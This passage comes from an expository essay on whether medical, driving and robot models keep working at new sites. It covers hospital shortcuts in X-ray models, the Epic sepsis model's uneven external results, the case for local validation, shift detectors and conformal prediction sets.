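| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test images but lower within each hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data but only 20% of the other images. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861 on the combined test. The network's 0.931 therefore partly reflected its ability to tell the hospitals apart. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana was about the same as its score within Mount Sinai, though Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

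A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Zech and colleagues then tested whether differences in disease rates encourage networks to use the hospital as a shortcut. They built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and the same total number of pneumonia cases. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network did about equally well on new patients from those hospitals and in Indiana. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the score on the training hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

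Each network trained at a single hospital scored lower at the other hospital than the network trained there. At Mount Sinai, the NIH network scored 0.107 less than the local one. At NIH, the Mount Sinai network scored 0.085 less than it had at Mount Sinai, but only 0.033 less than the local network. Part of that 0.085 drop may reflect a harder test, since the local network at NIH scored only 0.750, compared with 0.802 for the local network at Mount Sinai. The hospitals produced their labels in different ways, which could make one test harder than the other.

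### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The best-known frozen model in routine use is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the first version as a regression with static coefficients, so every hospital used the same weights.

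*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

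Some of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers consider too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A model can therefore look worse at a new site because the testers there define the outcome differently. That doesn't show the first version of Epic's model was reliable, since its results elsewhere were also very uneven. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) puts its AUC in external tests between 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.83.

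Epic's second version, from 2022, can be tuned on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it before use. The first version kept running in the background on the same patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version beat it at every site:

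| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC, second version | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged visits that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tuning. The second version is also a different kind of model, built from decision trees, and Epic had dealt with several known faults in the first. No site used the new model untuned, so Wong and colleagues say they can't comment on how it would have performed without tuning.

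Even after tuning, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an alert threshold of 37 caught 60% of the cases at Emory. The same threshold would have caught a smaller share in Michigan, where catching 60% took a threshold of 14. Differences between the patients probably explain some of this variation. At Emory, 72% of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan, and sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict. Local training is unlikely to remove that kind of difference.

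The AUCs also leave out patients the system could not score reliably. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Even among the remaining patients, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

Some sepsis models have performed better at new sites. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a test of Sepsis Watch, a model used at Duke University Hospital, on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* (2026) calls the model's performance across health systems strong but adds that such results remain uncommon. In intensive care, *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models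 in healthcare* (2026) found that simple models trained only on local data often beat complex ones trained elsewhere.

### Whether to test at every site instead

Results this uneven have led some researchers to abandon the idea of certifying a medical model once for all hospitals. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, object to treating broad generalisability as the standard for a useful model. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, expect results to differ between places because patients and measurement methods vary, and both change over time. A good result at one outside hospital is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform at another, or at the same hospital five years later.

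In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and keep repeating the test afterwards. They also complain that a study at an outside hospital is often the last check before a model goes into use, because few researchers then measure whether the model helps anyone. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) also argue for local evaluation.

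In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, accepts that a model based only on biology should work the same way for everybody. For other models, Shah would have hospitals share the method for building one and let each hospital build its own, which amounts to saying that a new environment needs new tuning.

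Some hospitals have too few patients to build a model, and some have too few even to test one. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that leaving regions with little data out of medical datasets may perpetuate health inequality. Celi also co-wrote the paper by Futoma and colleagues, so this concern comes partly from people who favour local testing.

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues start from the same problem. For rural patients, the only choice may be between a model from elsewhere and no model, so it matters how well a model works away from where it was trained. If Harvard and Stanford each used only the model trained on their own patients, it wouldn't matter that each model did worse at the other site.

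A hospital can estimate how much data it needs to test a model. Suppose a sepsis model catches 60% of cases, and the hospital wants to measure that percentage to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. It would need about 92 patients with sepsis. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate of 2.2%, that takes about 4,200 visits, which MetroHealth receives in about 16 days. A small hospital with 2,000 visits a year would need about two years, and its patients or equipment might have changed by then.

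Local testing is clearly right for large hospitals, where the burden is small compared with the harm of a bad model. Small hospitals could pool their test results with similar ones nearby, but they would have to assume that the hospitals are similar enough. Testing only shows whether a model works. If it doesn't, a hospital with too little data to train another still needs someone to build a model that generalises better.

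### Cars in new cities

Driving companies also prepare for each new city, so their launches are hard to interpret as tests of a frozen model. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has usually built a detailed map of a city and driven there with a person at the wheel before carrying passengers. A frozen model can use the map as context, but any training on recordings from those drives is tuning. Wayve, a British company, designs its system to drive without such maps, although the company can still train it on local driving.

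A successful launch in either case shows that the company's whole procedure works in that city. It shows zero-tuning generalisation only if the company did not change the model's weights after its cars first collected data there. Crash rates from later months come from a system that has had even more time to learn the streets.

### Robots in unfamiliar rooms

In *Contact-Anchored Policies*, Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) kept their robot's weights fixed in every new room. They trained one network for each of three skills: picking things up, opening doors and drawers, and closing them. People recorded the training demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and an iPhone, producing 20,365 demonstrations from 424 environments, 23 hours in all. That is about 48 demonstrations per environment, close to the 50 that Lin, Hu and colleagues settled on.

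Along with the camera image, the network receives a point in space where the gripper should touch the object. In the main tests, a person supplied this point. The researchers then let Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that can locate objects in pictures, choose it from a written request. Finally, they allowed up to ten retries, with another model deciding whether each attempt had worked:

| Skill | Person chose the point | Model chose the point | Model chose, with retries |
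|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 83% | 81% | 90% |
| Opening | 81% | 80% | 91% |
| Closing | 96% | 97% | 98% |

The picking tests used 25 new objects in five new scenes, including a kitchen and a meeting room. The opening and closing tests used five new cabinet doors and five new drawers. Success rates hardly changed when a model chose the point instead of a person, so human help was evidently not essential. Without the point, however, a network trained to close doors and drawers succeeded only 58% of the time. Part of the generalisation therefore came from the larger model that found the object, which had much broader training. In simulation, that model led the robot to the wrong object more often as the researchers added other objects to the scene.

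Cui and colleagues also sent their networks to Hello Robot, UCLA and Ai2 for what they call independent evaluations, and report that the results broadly matched their own. People from all three organisations are among the paper's authors, so the testers were not outsiders in the usual sense. The evaluations still help guard against the common problem of a robot that works only when its builders run it. In the researchers' own tests on three other robot arms, picking succeeded 70% to 83% of the time, but each arm stayed in one place, so those tests are evidence about new arms and objects more than about new rooms.

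Most of the failures that remained after retries happened because the model that checked the robot's work wrongly reported success, so the robot stopped trying. In a longer task, which involved fetching coffee beans from a cabinet, the robot sometimes opened the door only partway, the checker accepted this, and the robot then hit the door. An operator who relied on the checker's reports would have overestimated the success rate.

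### Failures that nobody records

Hospitals can miss failures in a similar way. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both missed a case and the patient went untreated, the study recorded no sepsis and therefore no error. The alerts may also have influenced the labels, because a doctor who sees an alert may order the tests and drugs that count as evidence of sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate.

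One way to avoid this influence is to run a model silently, so that nobody sees its scores during the test. The four health systems could not do that for both versions, because they depended on a working alarm. The researchers were somewhat reassured that the share of patients with sepsis stayed about the same after the switch. All the sites had also used the first version's alerts, so the new model replaced an alarm that doctors already knew.

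The sites that get studied may also be unrepresentative. The four systems were large, had already used Epic's software for years and employed people who could run the study. Selective publication can add further bias. Suppose 100 hospitals try a model and it works well in 60. If half of the successes lead to a published report but only a tenth of the failures do, readers will find 30 successes and 4 failures, a success rate of 88%. Published results can also make a model look worse than it is, since researchers may be more likely to investigate a model that their colleagues complain about. Without a list of every site that tried a model, readers can't tell which bias is larger.

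Field studies are also poor at identifying causes. When a model does worse at a new hospital, the patients, the equipment, the definition of the disease and the staff's habits have usually all changed. To show that disease rates mattered, Zech and colleagues had to build training sets that differed only in those rates.

### Recognising an unfamiliar site

Müller and colleagues propose a detector that is meant to warn users before a model makes its first wrong prediction at a new site. It needs only unlabelled inputs from the site, and raises an alarm if the summary of those inputs is too far from the nearest summaries in the training data. The developer sets this threshold by computing the same distance for held-out sets from the training environments and picking a value that, say, 95% of them stay below. About 5% of sets from familiar environments will then cause a false alarm.

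A set of inputs from a new site can reveal a shift that a single input can't. Suppose a blood measurement averages 95, 100 and 105 at three training hospitals, with a standard deviation of 10 among patients at each. At a new hospital the average is 115. A single patient with a reading of 115 would be unremarkable at the third training hospital. But the average of 100 patients typically differs from the hospital's true average by only about 1, so an average of 115 is clearly outside the range of the training hospitals.

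The researchers tested this on the bicycle rental data, where the models had trained on every season except winter. Distances between summaries separated winter from the familiar seasons perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The same method applied to single inputs reached 0.58, not much better than guessing. The summary-based detector would therefore have warned of the model's large errors in winter.

They also used the detector to switch between two models for the coloured digits. One uses colour, which is misleading in the reversed environment, and the other uses only shape:

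| Model | Accuracy in familiar environments | Accuracy in the reversed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, which uses colour | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Shape-only model | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on sets of images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on single images | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Switching based on sets lost almost no performance in either environment. At least on this problem, this largely removes the trade-off between average accuracy and safety that invariance methods face. But it requires a robust model to switch to, which the researchers assumed they already had. For many real tasks, no such model exists, and the system would have to stop and ask for help.

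A more serious limitation is that the detector measures whether a site is unfamiliar, not whether the model will fail there. A network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from almost every time, so a detector sensitive to the same features would probably raise the alarm at every new hospital. In Indiana the alarm would have been little use, because the network trained on both other hospitals did about as well there as it did within Mount Sinai. After an alarm, a hospital can sensibly collect some labelled cases and measure the model's accuracy. The detector is mainly useful for deciding when to do this, including when a new scanner arrives at a site that has already passed its test.

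### Returning more than one answer

A model can also indicate uncertainty about a case by returning several possible answers. Tsibulsky and colleagues compared two ways of building such models, aiming to include the correct answer for 90% of the cases in every class in each environment.

The simpler way, robust conformal prediction, starts with an ordinary classifier trained on pooled data. For each training environment $e$ and each label $y$, it finds the highest threshold $t_{e,y}$ that still catches 90% of the inputs whose correct label is $y$. With $f_y(x)$ for the classifier's score, it then includes $y$ in the answer whenever

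$$f_y(x) > \min_e\, t_{e,y}.$$

If three training hospitals need thresholds of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 to catch 90% of their tumours, the system will list "tumour" for any score above 0.2 at every site, because the most difficult training hospital requires that much caution.

The second method, SET-COVER, trains the network for the purpose from the start. With $h(x)$ for the set of labels that it returns and $N$ for the number of training examples, the goal is

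$$\min_h\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N |h(x_i)|\quad\text{subject to}\quad P_e\big[y\notin h(x)\mid y\big]\le 0.1\ \text{ for every } e \text{ and } y.$$

The method looks for the smallest sets that miss at most a tenth of each class in each training environment. During training, it keeps a separate weight for each combination of environment and label. If the network misses too many tumours from one patient, the weight on that patient's tumours goes up, then comes back down once the network meets the target.

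The researchers tested both on new environments in three image collections. The tumour scans have two possible labels and the others have three:

| Collection | Method | New environments that met the target | Typical number of labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photographs | Pooled training, one label | 8% | 1 |
| | Robust conformal | 43% | 1.17 |
| | SET-COVER | 72% | 1.10 |
| Tumour scans | Pooled training, one label | 63% | 1 |
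| | Robust conformal | 93% | 1.79 |
| | SET-COVER | 71% | 1.05 |
| Wildlife photographs | Pooled training, one label | 71% | 1 |
| | Robust conformal | 86% | 2.00 |
| | SET-COVER | 82% | 1.01 |

The 93% for tumour scans is less useful than it looks, because the system returned both labels, "tumour" and "no tumour", for most of the images (an average of 1.79 labels out of a possible two). A doctor would still have to examine nearly all of them. SET-COVER gave far more definite answers, but it missed the target for 29% of new patients.

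Even on the satellite photographs, where SET-COVER helped most, 28% of the new environments fell short, and the answers don't show which ones. Both methods set their level of caution based on the training environments, so at a site harder than all of them, they can give short, confident answers that are wrong.
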